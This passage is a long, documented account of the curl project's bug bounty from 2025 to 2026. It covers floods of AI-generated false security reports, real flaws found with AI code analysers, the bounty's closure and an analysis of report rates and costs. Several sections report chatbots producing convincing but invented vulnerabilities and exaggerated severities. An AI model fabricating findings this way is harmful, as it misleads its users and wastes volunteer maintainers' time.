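Two weeks later, he gave a firmer warning in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025), writing that the team would consider dropping the bounty completely later in the year unless the rate of slop came down. He did not say how far it had to fall. By his figures for the year so far, for every report marked as AI slop, the team had rejected two others that were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs, so the rules on AI could achieve little by themselves.

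### From August to December

Since May, Stenberg had hoped that publicity would teach people what chatbots could not do. On 16 August he gave a keynote on the subject at FrOSCon, an open-source conference in Bonn. All of the few hundred seats were taken, and people filled the stairs and stood along the walls, according to his blog post *AI slop attacks on the curl project* (Stenberg, 2025). In the talk's abstract, Stenberg (2025) explained that chatbots asked to find security problems tell users "something that sounds right", and that reporting these findings causes frustration and fatigue. The video had more than 5,000 views within a week, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 23, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025).

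The talk won him sympathy from other developers, but they were not the people sending the reports. In the interview with Holterhoff, he said the team had watched such reports multiply for about two years and had hoped things would improve. By the middle of 2025, the team had made ending the payments one of its plans, but it kept the bounty open through the end of the year.

In December, Stenberg (2025) posted on Mastodon a graph of curl's HackerOne reports and wrote, "This is not working". He said the number of reports was "going through the roof" and their quality "through the floor". Stefan Eissing, another curl developer, replied that the only winning move is not to play, a line from the film *WarGames*.

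A reader named Clemens pointed out that the number of reports would still have risen sharply without the 35 that Stenberg had marked as probable slop, and asked whether Stenberg had undercounted or something else had caused the rise. Stenberg answered that slop was very hard to identify. He suspected that many people were being misled by AI and then writing up its findings in their own words, which left no sign that AI was involved. If so, they were writing the reports themselves, as the May guidelines advised, but not following the guidelines' other advice to check first that the problem was real.

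## Accurate bug reports made with AI in late 2025

In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help. On 11 August, curl received a report from Big Sleep, a Google team that uses an AI agent to search software for unknown vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed the flaw and published it as CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) called this the first report that seemed to have used AI to find a real security problem in curl. He could not tell how much of the work people had done, and wrote that the whole process "felt very human".

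Many more accurate findings followed that autumn, while the team was still closing false reports.

### Joshua Rogers and ZeroPath

Most of the findings came from Joshua Rogers, an Australian security researcher with 15 years' experience. He told the podcast host Bressers (2025) that the cryptocurrency company he worked for wanted an AI tool to help with its code reviews, so he tested free trials of several products on open-source programs. He thought the best was ZeroPath, a commercial analyser that uses large language models to search source code for faults.

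At first, Rogers checked the findings himself before reporting them. He knew about Stenberg's public list of AI slop and was nervous about ending up on it, according to Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?*, an article based on interviews with both men. His first report reached curl on 16 September. It described how a malicious server could cause a buffer overflow in curl when curl used Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network, for FTP transfers.

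The overflow was real, but no user was in danger. Stenberg had introduced it in May 2024, in a change that also accidentally broke Kerberos FTP entirely. Stenberg (2025), in *Bye bye Kerberos FTP*, reasoned that nobody could be using the feature, since nobody had complained in more than a year. The team removed the feature and did not issue a CVE.

Rogers then began to report more faults, about 15 in all, in unrelated parts of the code that Stenberg had not looked at for years. Stenberg asked where they were coming from. When Rogers told him, Stenberg asked for the complete, unchecked results and offered to triage them himself.

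The first list had more than 200 possible faults. This surprised Stenberg, because the project already ran several other analysers and dealt with every warning they produced. He and Stefan Eissing went through the list in a couple of days and merged about 50 fixes. In a Mastodon post quoted by Willison, Stenberg described the findings as "mostly smaller bugs, but still bugs", with perhaps one or two security flaws among them. Rogers then sent lists of 47 and 158 more.

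By 17 October the team had worked through 809 possible issues from ZeroPath and from AISLE, another company with an AI analyser. About 15 per cent were confirmed problems that the team had fixed, according to *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025), which makes roughly 120. Other counts are higher. In *Retrospective*, Rogers put the number at around 150 for ZeroPath alone, and ZeroPath (2025) claimed nearly 170. ZeroPath had a product to sell, but its total included 20 changes that Rogers had submitted himself, and the scans were continuing.

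Only some of the other 85 per cent were false alarms. Rogers wrote that Stenberg had put ZeroPath's false positives at around 20 per cent. Many of the remaining findings were too minor to be worth fixing, or the maintainers did not quite agree with them.

Few of the faults threatened security. Most were bugs such as mixed-up variables, misread return codes and small memory leaks in unusual situations, and Elektroniktidningen reported that none of the first 50 was critical. Neither Stenberg's October post nor Rogers's two articles about the tools name a CVE that came from the lists.

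Stenberg also thought people were too impressed by the numbers, since curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release. The findings helped set a record, though. The project had merged more than 300 fixes by 17 October, 19 days before the release. He called the tools an evolution rather than a revolution, but said he might be speaking too early.

### How an AI code analyser works

A person who asks a chatbot to find a flaw in curl may give it one file, or no code at all. Curl has almost 180,000 lines of code. Rogers argued in *Hacking with AI SASTs* that nobody can simply give a model that much code and tell it to find vulnerabilities, because it needs a starting point. SAST, or static application security testing, examines source code without running it. The companies behind these tools keep much of their method secret, so Rogers inferred the usual steps from the tools' output and from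 what ZeroPath had published.

The tool first reads the source code and builds an index and a map of its structure, so that it can look up functions and variables later. Some tools also try to work out what the program is for. Without that context, they can make silly mistakes. For example, Rogers rejected a warning that Squid, a proxy server, could connect to outside addresses, which is what a proxy server is supposed to do.

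Next, the tool looks for suspicious code. It may run ordinary pattern searches with very loose settings, which produce many false leads, or ask the model about one function at a time. It then investigates each lead by following the data through other functions and files, a step that was missing from the WebSocket report of December 2023.

Finally, the tool tries to discard findings that are false, duplicated or impossible to trigger, and assigns a severity to the rest. Rogers found the severities close to random. The earlier steps match those that *How ZeroPath Works* (Karger, 2024) lists for ZeroPath, which validates a flaw after discovering it and before proposing a patch.

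Rogers got his best results by adding his own instruction for the tool to work out what the programmer had intended and report any code that did something else. In curl's code for logging in to servers, for example, a comment described the next line as removing a login method from the list of supported ones, but the line switched the method off if it was on, and on if it was off. Rogers compared older analysers to spell-checkers, which look for known mistakes, and the new ones to grammar checkers, which use context.

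Stenberg saw another advantage in the AI tools, which read all the source code without building it, including parts that hardly any other analyser had examined. Conventional analysers need a working build, and developers can build curl in countless combinations, with different libraries and for different systems. The AI tools can also read the code of outside libraries and find places where curl's code relies on wrong assumptions about them.

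One of his published findings was about TFTP, a simple protocol for transferring files. When a client asks for a file, the server picks a port, a numbered channel on its machine, and uses it for the whole transfer. The client is supposed to remember that port and ignore packets from anywhere else. The file arrives in numbered blocks, and the client acknowledges each one.

curl did not check where the packets came from. Each time one arrived, it replaced the server's address in its records with the address of whoever had sent the packet. An attacker on the same network could send a forged packet carrying the next block number. curl would accept the contents as part of the file, send its acknowledgement to the attacker and continue the transfer with them.

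No single line of this code looks wrong because the fault is a missing check, which a reviewer would notice only if they knew the protocol. Rogers was amazed that the tool had applied the rule, since none of the products he tested seemed to have internet access. The model had presumably learned it in training. The finding also identified the variable that changed and the call that changed it, so a maintainer could confirm the problem by reading a few lines.

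ZeroPath found a similar fault in curl's email code. The specification requires a client to recognise the server's keywords in capitals or lower case, but curl recognised only capitals. If a server offered encryption in lower case, curl could miss the offer and send the mail unencrypted.

The tools also had weaknesses. An outdated comment could cause them to report correct code as faulty, and ZeroPath often misread macros, the shorthand that C programmers define for pieces of code. None of the scanners found an infinite loop that Rogers had discovered by hand in a popular JavaScript package, even after he wrote a rule describing that kind of fault. They also gave different results each time they ran. Rogers liked this and ran repeated scans to find more bugs, but Stenberg worried in *[Daniel's week] October 3, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025) that findings he had dismissed would keep coming back. curl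 had dropped other analysers for that reason.

### AISLE's findings and the December CVEs

AISLE's work produced more confirmed vulnerabilities. Its researcher Stanislav Fort reported the first on 23 September, according to curl's *CVE-2025-10966* (2025). The flaw affected copies of curl that used the wolfSSH library for SFTP, an encrypted way of transferring files. These copies did not properly verify the server's identity, so an attacker could impersonate it. The team graded the flaw LOW and stopped supporting wolfSSH. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2025-10966* lists an award of $505. Fort also sent two lists totaling around 20 possible issues.

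In mid-December, curl had three vulnerabilities waiting for publication, and people had found all three with AI tools, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025). Fort had reported two of them:

- CVE-2025-13034, reported on 9 November and graded MEDIUM. Users can tell curl to accept a server only if it has a particular encryption key. curl skipped this check on some HTTP/3 connections if the user had also turned off the normal certificate check. The award was $2,540, according to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2025-13034*.
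- CVE-2025-14017, reported on 1 December and also graded MEDIUM. It concerned programs that make several connections at once to LDAP servers, which hold directories of users and other records. If the program turned off certificate checks for one connection, it could turn them off for the others by accident, as curl's *broken TLS options for threaded LDAPS* (2026) explains.

An anonymous HackerOne user reported the third, CVE-2025-14524, on 9 December. It was much like the password leak that Harry Sintonen had found a year earlier. If a website redirected curl to a mail or directory server, curl could send that server an access token meant for the website. This could happen only if someone using curl had allowed such redirects, and curl's *bearer token leak on cross-protocol redirect* (2026) calls the necessary settings "a highly unusual combination". The team rated its severity LOW. Five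 other reports arrived that week, and two were clearly AI slop.

The team published all three on 7 January 2026, along with three other vulnerabilities. Many of the false reports had been about memory overflows, a well-known danger in programs written in C. The flaws that Fort and the anonymous user found were mistakes in curl's logic, and according to the advisories, writing curl in another programming language would probably not have prevented them.

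AISLE counts five CVEs and 24 code changes from its work on curl in the months before the bounty closed. At FOSDEM in February 2026, Stenberg said the curl team had fixed more than 100 issues found by AI tools, a number it had already passed in October. In May, Stenberg (2026) estimated in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more CVEs.

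### Does the tool need a skilled user?

Stenberg attributed the difference between these findings and AI slop to the people using the tools. "A good tool in the hands of a competent person is a powerful combination," he told Elektroniktidningen. At FOSDEM, he said that people who asked AI for a security problem and did not verify the answer got "really stupid things". Somebody with good judgement still had to decide whether a finding was real and whether it mattered.

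Rogers's Kerberos report fits this description, because he examined the problem before reporting it. His long lists fit it less well, because he forwarded the tool's output without checking it. Stenberg had complained about other reporters doing this, but this time he had asked for it, and he and Eissing assessed the output themselves. They knew they were reading a list of possible bugs, and did not have to argue with a reporter who insisted that each one was a critical vulnerability.

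The quality of the tool also mattered. Rogers told Bressers that he had done nothing technologically interesting, although he had compared several products, written his own rule and run repeated scans. He guessed that someone who copied and pasted the results would have been right perhaps half the time, depending on the tool. That would have been far more accurate than the reports curl was getting from people using chatbots.

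Nobody has compared skilled and unskilled people using the same analyser on curl, so it is hard to separate the effect of skill from that of the tool. The anonymous reporter in December may have been an expert or may have had a good tool and some luck. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* also credits expertise, but the company has a commercial reason to do so. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, came closest to testing AI without people. In August 2025, the finalists' systems searched curl and other programs for planted flaws with no human help. After months of checking, Stenberg reported that they had found no real problems in curl. However, the contest was about finding the planted flaws, so this result is weak evidence of what the systems could have done with a different goal.

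The cases show that someone competent has to check the findings, though not necessarily the person who reports them. If the maintainers do the checking, even accurate reports can become a burden. Bressers worried about what would happen to a volunteer who had an hour a week for a project and received 60 bug reports at once. Rogers had seen something similar a few years earlier, after reporting about 50 faults he had found in Squid without AI. Squid's developers were grateful but had neither the time nor the money to fix them, and it took two and a half years to get through them all.

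## The decision of January 2026

Stenberg complained in December that the bounty was not working. He thought curl was entering possibly the most intense period of the year for reports. Nine arrived in Christmas week. The team confirmed one, and some of the others took a long time to disprove. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025) that reporters now almost always used AI, and that it made nearly every such report much longer than necessary. He thought 20 lines would have been enough for one 736-line report.

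Many of the reports around the new year were about "CRLF injection". CR (carriage return) and LF (line feed) are the two characters that end a line in many internet protocols. If a program copies a stranger's text into a protocol message without checking for these characters, the stranger can end the line early and add a command of their own. But in the reports sent to curl, only the person using curl could insert the characters. Stenberg noted that actual users never complained about this. The team added a paragraph to curl's disclosure policy saying that it does not accept CRLF injection as a security problem, because users are free to send such characters.

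Stenberg mentioned the new paragraph in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). curl had received 181 reports in 2025, up from 86 in 2024, and four more had arrived by January 2. He told readers to expect an announcement later that month about how the project would handle the growing number of reports.

### Seven reports in sixteen hours

A week later, the team had received ten reports in 2026. It had closed them all and considered none of them real, according to *[Daniel's week] January 9, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). At the start of the next week, seven more reports arrived within sixteen hours.

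In *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg wrote that some of these seven reports were "true and proper bugs", so it would be wrong to describe the seven as AI slop. He added that dealing with them all took a good while. The team concluded that none was a vulnerability. He did not say how many of the seven were written with AI. By the time of this email, curl had received twenty reports in sixteen days, compared with about one every two days in 2025.

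The team had been considering ending the bounty since the previous summer, and Stenberg had promised an announcement ten days before the seven reports. The reports may have hastened the decision, and Rudra (2026), in *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun*, presented them as the final trigger. On 14 July 2025, Patrick Monnerat, one of the bounty's top earners, suggested on curl's mailing list (2025) that the project drop HackerOne because it advertised the bounty too much. Stenberg replied that the team had discussed this briefly the same day and had more or less agreed to wait a few months. He also described much the same plan he carried out in January: without a bounty, curl would have no reason to stay on HackerOne, and GitHub might be a better place for the reports than a plain mailing list.

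### The pull request

On Wednesday 14 January, Stenberg opened a pull request (a proposed change that other developers can examine before a maintainer merges it) to remove all mention of the bounty from curl's documentation. The Register's *Curl shutters bug bounty program to remove incentive for submitting AI slop* gave the pull request's title as "BUG-BOUNTY.md: we stop the bug-bounty end of Jan 2026". Stenberg also posted about it on Mastodon.

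In his email two days later, he wrote that the main goal was to remove the "incentive for people to submit crap" and poorly researched reports, "AI generated or not". Reporters quoted this widely but often left out the last four words. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026) described the seven reports correctly, but ended its quotation just before those words and described the aim as reducing the number of AI-generated reports.

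In the same email, Stenberg expressed some second thoughts about ridicule. That week he had a long discussion with someone whose AI-generated report he had mocked on Mastodon. The person told him that he had ruined their professional life. He thought this was an exaggeration, because he knew the person only by a hacker alias used on one report, and he had mocked so many reporters that nobody could tell which one he was writing about. But the conversation reminded him that these were often ordinary people who had been misled and might learn from the experience. This one might be a teenager who had made a single mistake. He decided to show some restraint, but he still meant to expose the worst offenders and worried that this would be harder after leaving HackerOne.

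### The press arrives first

Stenberg had planned to explain his reasons in a blog post, but journalists found the pull request before he published the post. By the evening of 20 January, readers of Slashdot's *cURL Removes Bug Bounties* (2026) were arguing about an interview he had given to the Swedish electronics news site Elektroniktidningen. In the site's article, *cURL removes bug bounties*, he said that AI slop "and bad reports in general" had been increasing even more, and that the project had to "brake the flood in order not to drown".

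Stenberg told the German news site heise online that the change was "just a PR still", so technically only a proposal, but that it was going to happen. He confirmed that it had to do with the tsunami of AI slop. *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties* (Goodin, 2026), an Ars Technica article, opens by quoting his statement of Thursday 22 January that it was not in the project's power to change how "all these people and their slop machines" behaved. The article's headline also included his phrase "intact mental health".

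Without an announcement, reporters had to work out the new arrangements from files that were still changing. heise online found that curl's website still referred to the bounty, and warned that people reporting a flaw by email might have to show a long involvement with curl. However, the passage it quoted describes the requirements for joining the security team's private list, not for writing to it.

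In *[Daniel's week] January 23, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg complained of a "whirlwind" of articles about a pull request he had not yet merged. He was not used to the press writing about something before he did, and he found it inefficient because people kept asking him questions he had planned to answer in a post he had not yet published. He intended to merge the change and publish the post early the following week, and to keep the bounty open for the rest of the month.

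On Monday 26 January, Stenberg sent a short notice to the project's mailing list, *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), with a link to the finished post. This left five days to claim a reward. The bounty closed that Saturday, while he was in Brussels for FOSDEM, and he confirmed that it was "gone" in *[Daniel's week] February 6, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

### Three reasons

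In the announcement on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg blamed a combination of three bad trends: "mind-numbing AI slop", "humans doing worse than ever" in the reports they wrote themselves, and an "apparent will to poke holes rather than to help" among too many reporters.

AI was therefore only part of his case, although it is hard to say how large a part. In December he had suspected that many people were rewriting a chatbot's findings in their own words. If he was right, some of the poor human reports also began with AI, and nobody could tell which ones. Whether a report began with AI made little difference to the team's workload. In the case of the CRLF reports, a person could easily have reached the same mistaken conclusion without a chatbot, and the team would still have had to explain why curl's behaviour was intentional.

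The complaint about poking holes concerns motive, which is harder to judge from a report. A researcher who exaggerates a small bug may be after money or recognition, or may believe that it is dangerous. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that the team spent far too much time on findings that were "not real, exaggerated, or misunderstood". Only "not real" fits slop like the invented HTTP/3 function, while the other two descriptions can apply to reports of real bugs, perhaps including some of the seven that had arrived together.

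Stenberg returned to the subject in FOSDEM's closing keynote on 1 February, the day after the bounty ended, before a full 1,500-seat room. He argued that the problem was mainly people using AI badly, and that they would continue as long as it was easy and marketers told them it worked.

### Four measures

The announcement contained four measures:

- curl would no longer pay for security reports, whatever the severity of the flaw.
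- It would stop recommending HackerOne as the place to report security problems.
- People would instead report suspected vulnerabilities on GitHub, through its feature for private reports.
- The team would continue to ban people immediately, and ridicule them publicly, for wasting its time with bad reports.

Stenberg said the project was leaving HackerOne because it did not need the platform without a bounty and because a move would make the change obvious at once. The move was the shortest-lived of the measures. On 25 February, the team called it a mistake on daniel.haxx.se and decided to return to HackerOne.

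The project also replaced its security.txt, a file that a website keeps at a standard address to tell people where to report flaws. An older version, preserved in FireBounty's directory of such files (2023), lists an email address and curl's HackerOne page and does not mention rewards or punishment. The new version kept the email address but replaced the HackerOne page with a GitHub page. The team later stopped taking reports by email because it lost track of them. In the new file, the project offered "NO (zero) rewards" but promised "gratitude and acknowledgments" for confirmed problems. It also warned that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time on "crap reports".

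The new file was online by 23 January, when Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, recommended its third sentence, about ridicule, to a mailing list on open-source security. Solar Designer (2026) posted the full text to the same list two days later, in *Vulnerability management and Open Source*. So for at least a week, the curl project was telling researchers on its website to expect no reward while its bounty was still open on HackerOne.

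Stenberg's pull request also replaced the old bounty rules with a short notice. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quoted a draft saying the project had "concluded the hard way" that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to find and make up problems in bad faith. The version shipped with curl's next release, 8.19.0, keeps the argument but drops those four words. Both versions also say the project will not help researchers get rewards for curl flaws from anyone else. Without that sentence, researchers might have expected the team to keep helping them claim money from an outside fund such as the IBB.

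### What stayed the same

The notice ends by assuring readers that the project still values valid vulnerability reports and that the team will continue to investigate them, publish advisories and credit the finders.

Stenberg did not ban the use of AI, and the project was still working with several AI analysers. The measures also did not affect people who offered changes to curl's code. These pull requests were not a problem, and the project had never paid for them.

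He was much less sure that the measures would work. When a Mastodon user predicted that they would not stop the slop, he replied that nothing could, but removing "a strong incentive" might slow it down. He had recognised in July that ending the bounty could do little about people who were not looking for money, and that it might discourage good researchers. In his email of 16 January, he wrote that people would still report actual vulnerabilities without being paid, but he qualified this with "We believe, hope really".

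He repeated these doubts in the announcement and did not rule out bringing the bounty back. On 4 February, four days after it closed, he posted on Mastodon that, according to early data, turning it off "may not make much difference".

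## What curl's report figures show, 2019 to January 2026

When Stenberg announced the closure on daniel.haxx.se, he wrote that "somewhere north of 15%" of reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5 per cent had since the start of 2025. Readers can check his claim against the running totals he had published occasionally since the bounty's first anniversary.

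### The running totals

The earliest totals are in *curl's bug bounty one year in* (Stenberg, 2020). Two more come from Stenberg's Mastodon account, bagder: a note on the fifth anniversary and *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*. Most of the others come from his blog posts. "Ordinary bugs" are reports that the team closed as informative.

| Date | Reports so far | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Paid so far |
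|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 112 | 6 | – | $1,400 |
| January 2024 | 415 | 64 | 77 | over $70,000 |
| April 2024 | 439 | 69 | 86 | almost $80,000 |
| October 2024 | 477 | 73 | 92 | $84,260 |
| April 2025 | 520 | 78 | 104 | – |
| July 2025 | – | 81 | – | over $90,000 |
| September 2025 | almost 600 | – | – | – |
| January 2026 | about 700 | 87 | – | over $100,000 |

In October 2024, 311 of the 477 reports were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs, and the team was still assessing one.

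The last total of reports, 702, is an estimate. It is the sum of 415 reports from before 2024, 86 from 2024, 181 from 2025 and the 20 that Stenberg had counted by 16 January 2026. The same method gives 641 for late November 2025, which fits with "almost 600" in September.

### The confirmed rate, period by period

A few bad months are hard to see in a running total that includes several years of older reports. Subtracting an earlier total from a later one gives the rate for the period between them.

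| Period | New reports | Newly confirmed | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2020 | 112 | 6 | 5.4% |
| April 2020 to January 2024 | 303 | 58 | 19.1% |
| January to October 2024 | 62 | 9 | 14.5% |
| October 2024 to April 2025 | 43 | 5 | 11.6% |
| April 2025 to January 2026 | about 182 | 9 | about 5% |

The first half of Stenberg's claim is true on average. By October 2024 the team had confirmed just over 15 per cent of all reports since the launch, and at FOSDEM, according to LWN, he recalled that about one in six used to be real. But in the bounty's first year the rate was about as low as in 2025, even though no chatbots were involved. Stenberg estimated that about 80 per cent of that year's reports were about things the rules excluded, such as the project's email setup or outsiders being able to tell which web server it ran. The team dismissed them quickly. These reports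 became less frequent as the novelty wore off, and over the next four years nearly one report in five was real.

The rate fell to almost 13 per cent in 2024, or 11 of the 86 reports, according to *[Daniel's week] November 28, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025). *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) gives a higher figure for 2024, 15 to 16 per cent. The drop from 19 per cent could easily be chance. The team confirmed five of 24 reports between January and April 2024 and only four of 38 between April and October, so one or two chance finds could change the rate for several months.

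The drop to 5 per cent is much too large for that. It also came later than "starting 2025" suggests, beginning around the time of the HTTP/3 report in May. In the same announcement, Stenberg dated the start of the decline to the second half of 2024, and the totals do show a busy end to that year, with 24 reports between his October count and New Year. Only 19 more arrived between January and late April 2025, when he wrote that no reports were waiting. By then the last confirmed vulnerability was 90 days old, but of the 43 reports since October, five had described vulnerabilities and 12 had described ordinary bugs. That made 40 per cent of them useful in some way, slightly better than the programme's average up to then.

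For the calendar year 2025, "below 5%" is a little too low. In late November, with 140 reports received, Stenberg put the figure at "below 6%". If the team had confirmed 75 vulnerabilities by the end of 2024 and 87 by the time the bounty closed, about 12 belong to 2025, which is between 6 and 7 per cent of 181. Stenberg may have used a different count. According to *A curl 2025 review* (Stenberg, 2025), the project published nine CVEs that year, which is just under 5 per cent of 181, but that leaves out the six vulnerabilities that were awaiting publication on 7 January.

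Whichever of these counts is used, the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities that year was at most half the 2024 share.

### More reports, but about as many real flaws

From spring 2020 to spring 2025, the team received about seven reports a month. From then until mid-January 2026 it received about 21 a month, with most of the increase near the end. Between 28 November and 31 December it received 41 reports, or nearly nine a week. In the worst of those weeks, described in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025), twelve reports arrived through HackerOne and the team confirmed none of them. The twenty reports of early January 2026 came at the same pace as December's, so the seven that arrived within sixteen hours were not a new surge.

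The number of real vulnerabilities hardly changed, at about 11 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The share of reports that were confirmed halved because the number of reports doubled.

Stenberg suggested in his announcement that the rate might also have fallen because researchers had already found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years. The figures give this some support. The team confirmed almost 16 vulnerabilities a year between April 2020 and January 2024, and about a quarter fewer in later years. People used AI tools to find at least five of the vulnerabilities reported in 2025, including the one from Google's Big Sleep and those from AISLE, and without these tools the total would probably have been even lower. But if the team had still received about 80 reports a year, 12 real ones would have made a rate of about 15 per cent. The shortage of easy flaws can therefore explain the fall from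 19 per cent to about 15, and the extra reports caused the rest.

Only three of the 73 vulnerabilities confirmed by October 2024 were rated HIGH severity, and all nine CVEs published in 2025 were rated LOW or MEDIUM.

### How many reports were AI slop?

Stenberg's published estimates of AI slop range from 20 to 70 per cent of reports. In July 2025 he put it at about 20 per cent of the year's submissions. In a November email he listed six slop reports for 2024 and 28 for 2025 so far, the latter again exactly 20 per cent of the year's submissions. In his February 2026 FOSDEM slides he gave a range of "30-70% of submissions" and cautioned that the "Exact rate is hard to assess".

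The two estimates probably measure different things. For the lower one he counted, in his words, "rather conservatively", including only reports he was confident enough to label. The higher one seems to include reports he suspected but could not prove. In the November email he defended this suspicion by writing that he could find no other explanation for "why security researchers have become so stupid this year".

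That is an argument by elimination, and not a strong one, but we can calculate how much slop would explain the fall. If 15 per cent of the reports without AI slop were real, as before, the 12 vulnerabilities of 2025 would have come from 80 such reports. The other 101, or 56 per cent of the total, would have been slop, which is well inside his range. If 30 per cent were slop, only about 9 per cent of the remaining reports would have been real, so human reporters would also have become much worse. If only the 20 per cent he could identify were slop, 8 per cent of the rest would have been real.

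AI slop could therefore account for the whole decline or for less than half of it, and the totals aren't enough to determine which. HackerOne compared curl with similar projects and found that most saw no such rise, which makes it hard to blame the availability of chatbots alone.

The team also assigned all the other labels. It decided what counted as a vulnerability, and it sometimes changed its mind. In early 2020 it announced a vulnerability, CVE-2019-15601, then withdrew it after concluding that it was not a flaw. Around the new year of 2026 it added a paragraph on CRLF injection that ruled out a whole class of reports. A less strict team would have confirmed more reports, and the totals don't rule out that the team grew stricter as it tired. But a change of standards would not explain why the number of reports doubled, or why so many of them described things that did not exist.

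The HackerOne figures also omit reports sent by email. In the week when the team confirmed none of the twelve reports on the platform, it also received good ones, some of them by email. A rate based only on HackerOne submissions therefore slightly understates the quality of the reports curl received.

### What a real vulnerability cost in working time

By Stenberg's estimate of July 2025, with three or four people spending from half an hour to three hours each, a report took between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. The number of reports the team had to read for each real vulnerability then gives a rough price:

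- At a confirmed rate of 15 per cent, the team read about seven reports for each real one, which took 10 to 80 person-hours.
- At 5 per cent, it read twenty, which took 30 to 240 person-hours.

The upper figures are not realistic as averages, since they assume that four people spent three hours on every report. Even the lower figures are too high for the early years, when about two-thirds of the reports were rubbish that the team could usually dismiss in minutes.

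If a crude report took one person ten minutes, and only the rest went through the full discussion, then each vulnerability confirmed by October 2024 had taken the team between 4 and 28 person-hours. The time per vulnerability in 2025 depends on how many reports were still crude enough to dismiss at a glance. Some were, like the complaints that curl could read local files. With the same mix of crude and careful reports as before, the time would have tripled, because the confirmed rate fell to a third of its earlier level. If every false report had needed a proper investigation, it would have risen about eightfold. The actual increase must lie between the two, which explains why Stenberg could tolerate a confirmed rate of 5 per cent in 2020, when people reported an editable wiki, but not in 2025, when they sent long technical arguments.

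These hours were the greatest burden for Stenberg's six part-time colleagues. If each had only three hours a week for curl, as Stenberg thought some might, they had 18 hours in total. If each of the twelve reports in that December week had taken two of them just half an hour each, they would have spent 12 of those hours on reports that contained no vulnerability.

Some of this time was useful, because reports that failed as vulnerabilities sometimes led the team to ordinary bugs. In his first email of 2026, Stenberg wrote that he had spent much of the holidays debunking reports and fixing the bugs they had turned up. The estimate also leaves out the work that followed real reports, such as writing the fix and the advisory.

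### Two totals for the money

When the technology news site The Stack covered the closure, it noted that Stenberg's figures differed from those on curl's HackerOne page. Stenberg said the bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, but the page showed $16,300 and 82 resolved reports.

The page probably showed only what curl had paid from its own funds. By September 2021 the project had paid out almost $17,000, close to the displayed amount. It joined the Internet Bug Bounty that month, and from then on the fund set the rewards, according to curl's *BUG-BOUNTY.md*. Stenberg (2022), in *Increased CVE activity in curl?*, put the total at over $40,000 by August 2022, with about $30,000 of it from the previous twelve months. Leaving out the fund's payments would roughly reconcile the two totals. The five missing reports are harder to explain, but they may be vulnerabilities that people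 sent in by email.

Stenberg's larger figure is therefore the better measure of what researchers earned. The average reward was about $1,220 up to October 2024 and stayed near that level until the end, so a real vulnerability cost no more in prize money in 2025 than before. Even at 30 person-hours of triage per vulnerability, the team's time was worth more than the reward to anyone who valued it above about $40 an hour. Curl received a fifth of what the Internet Bug Bounty paid, or about $305 when the finder got an average reward. That was roughly $10 per hour of triage at 30 hours per vulnerability, and little more than a dollar per hour at 240.

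## Why cash rewards attracted false reports

The curl team's case against the reward comes down to simple arithmetic. Someone who cares only about money will send a report when:

chance of payment × reward > cost of producing the report

curl paid roughly $500 for a flaw rated LOW. If a sender has a 1 per cent chance of earning that reward, a report earns $5 on average. (The chance and the working times are illustrative.) A sender who needs four hours to read the code and write up a finding makes $1.25 an hour, and almost anyone has a better use for the time. If a chatbot does the work in ten minutes, the sender makes $30 an hour.

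A person who values their time at $20 an hour needs a 16 per cent chance of success to justify four hours of work, but only a 0.7 per cent chance to justify ten minutes.

The chatbot costs very little to use. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the prices of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, the model could read 50,000 tokens of code (a token is a word or part of one) and write a 5,000-token report for less than 40 cents.

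Careless reports had always been easy to produce, but they were also quick to reject. Chatbots made it easy to produce reports that looked well researched. Stenberg told Holterhoff that two years earlier, a report with any substance meant that its sender had spent time thinking and testing, which gave the system a "built-in sort of balance". *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, an article from Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, makes the same point. To write a convincing report, people used to have to understand the code, reproduce the fault and build a demonstration, and this work acted as an unintended filter.

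### The maintainers' side of the sum

The sender's calculation leaves out the maintainers' time. By Stenberg's estimate, a report the team discussed took between 1.5 and 12 person-hours, or 9 to 72 times the ten minutes in the example. If an hour of the team's time is worth $40, a report that earns its sender $5 on average costs the maintainers at least $60. Economists call this an external cost, because the person who causes it does not pay it.

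Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of generating possible vulnerabilities from the cost of validating them. They calculate the validation cost by multiplying the number of candidates by the time each takes to check and the checker's hourly pay, and they count validation as part of producing a finding. By that standard, the people who sent AI slop to curl had not yet found anything, because they had left validation, the more expensive step, to the maintainers.

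Bigger rewards for more severe flaws also gave people a reason to exaggerate. By 2024 curl's typical award for a HIGH flaw was almost ten times that for a LOW one, and a sender lost nothing by claiming the higher grade. According to LWN, Stenberg called the large payout a "pipe dream" at FOSDEM and said it was why every report was labelled critical.

### Why reputation and bans did not deter senders

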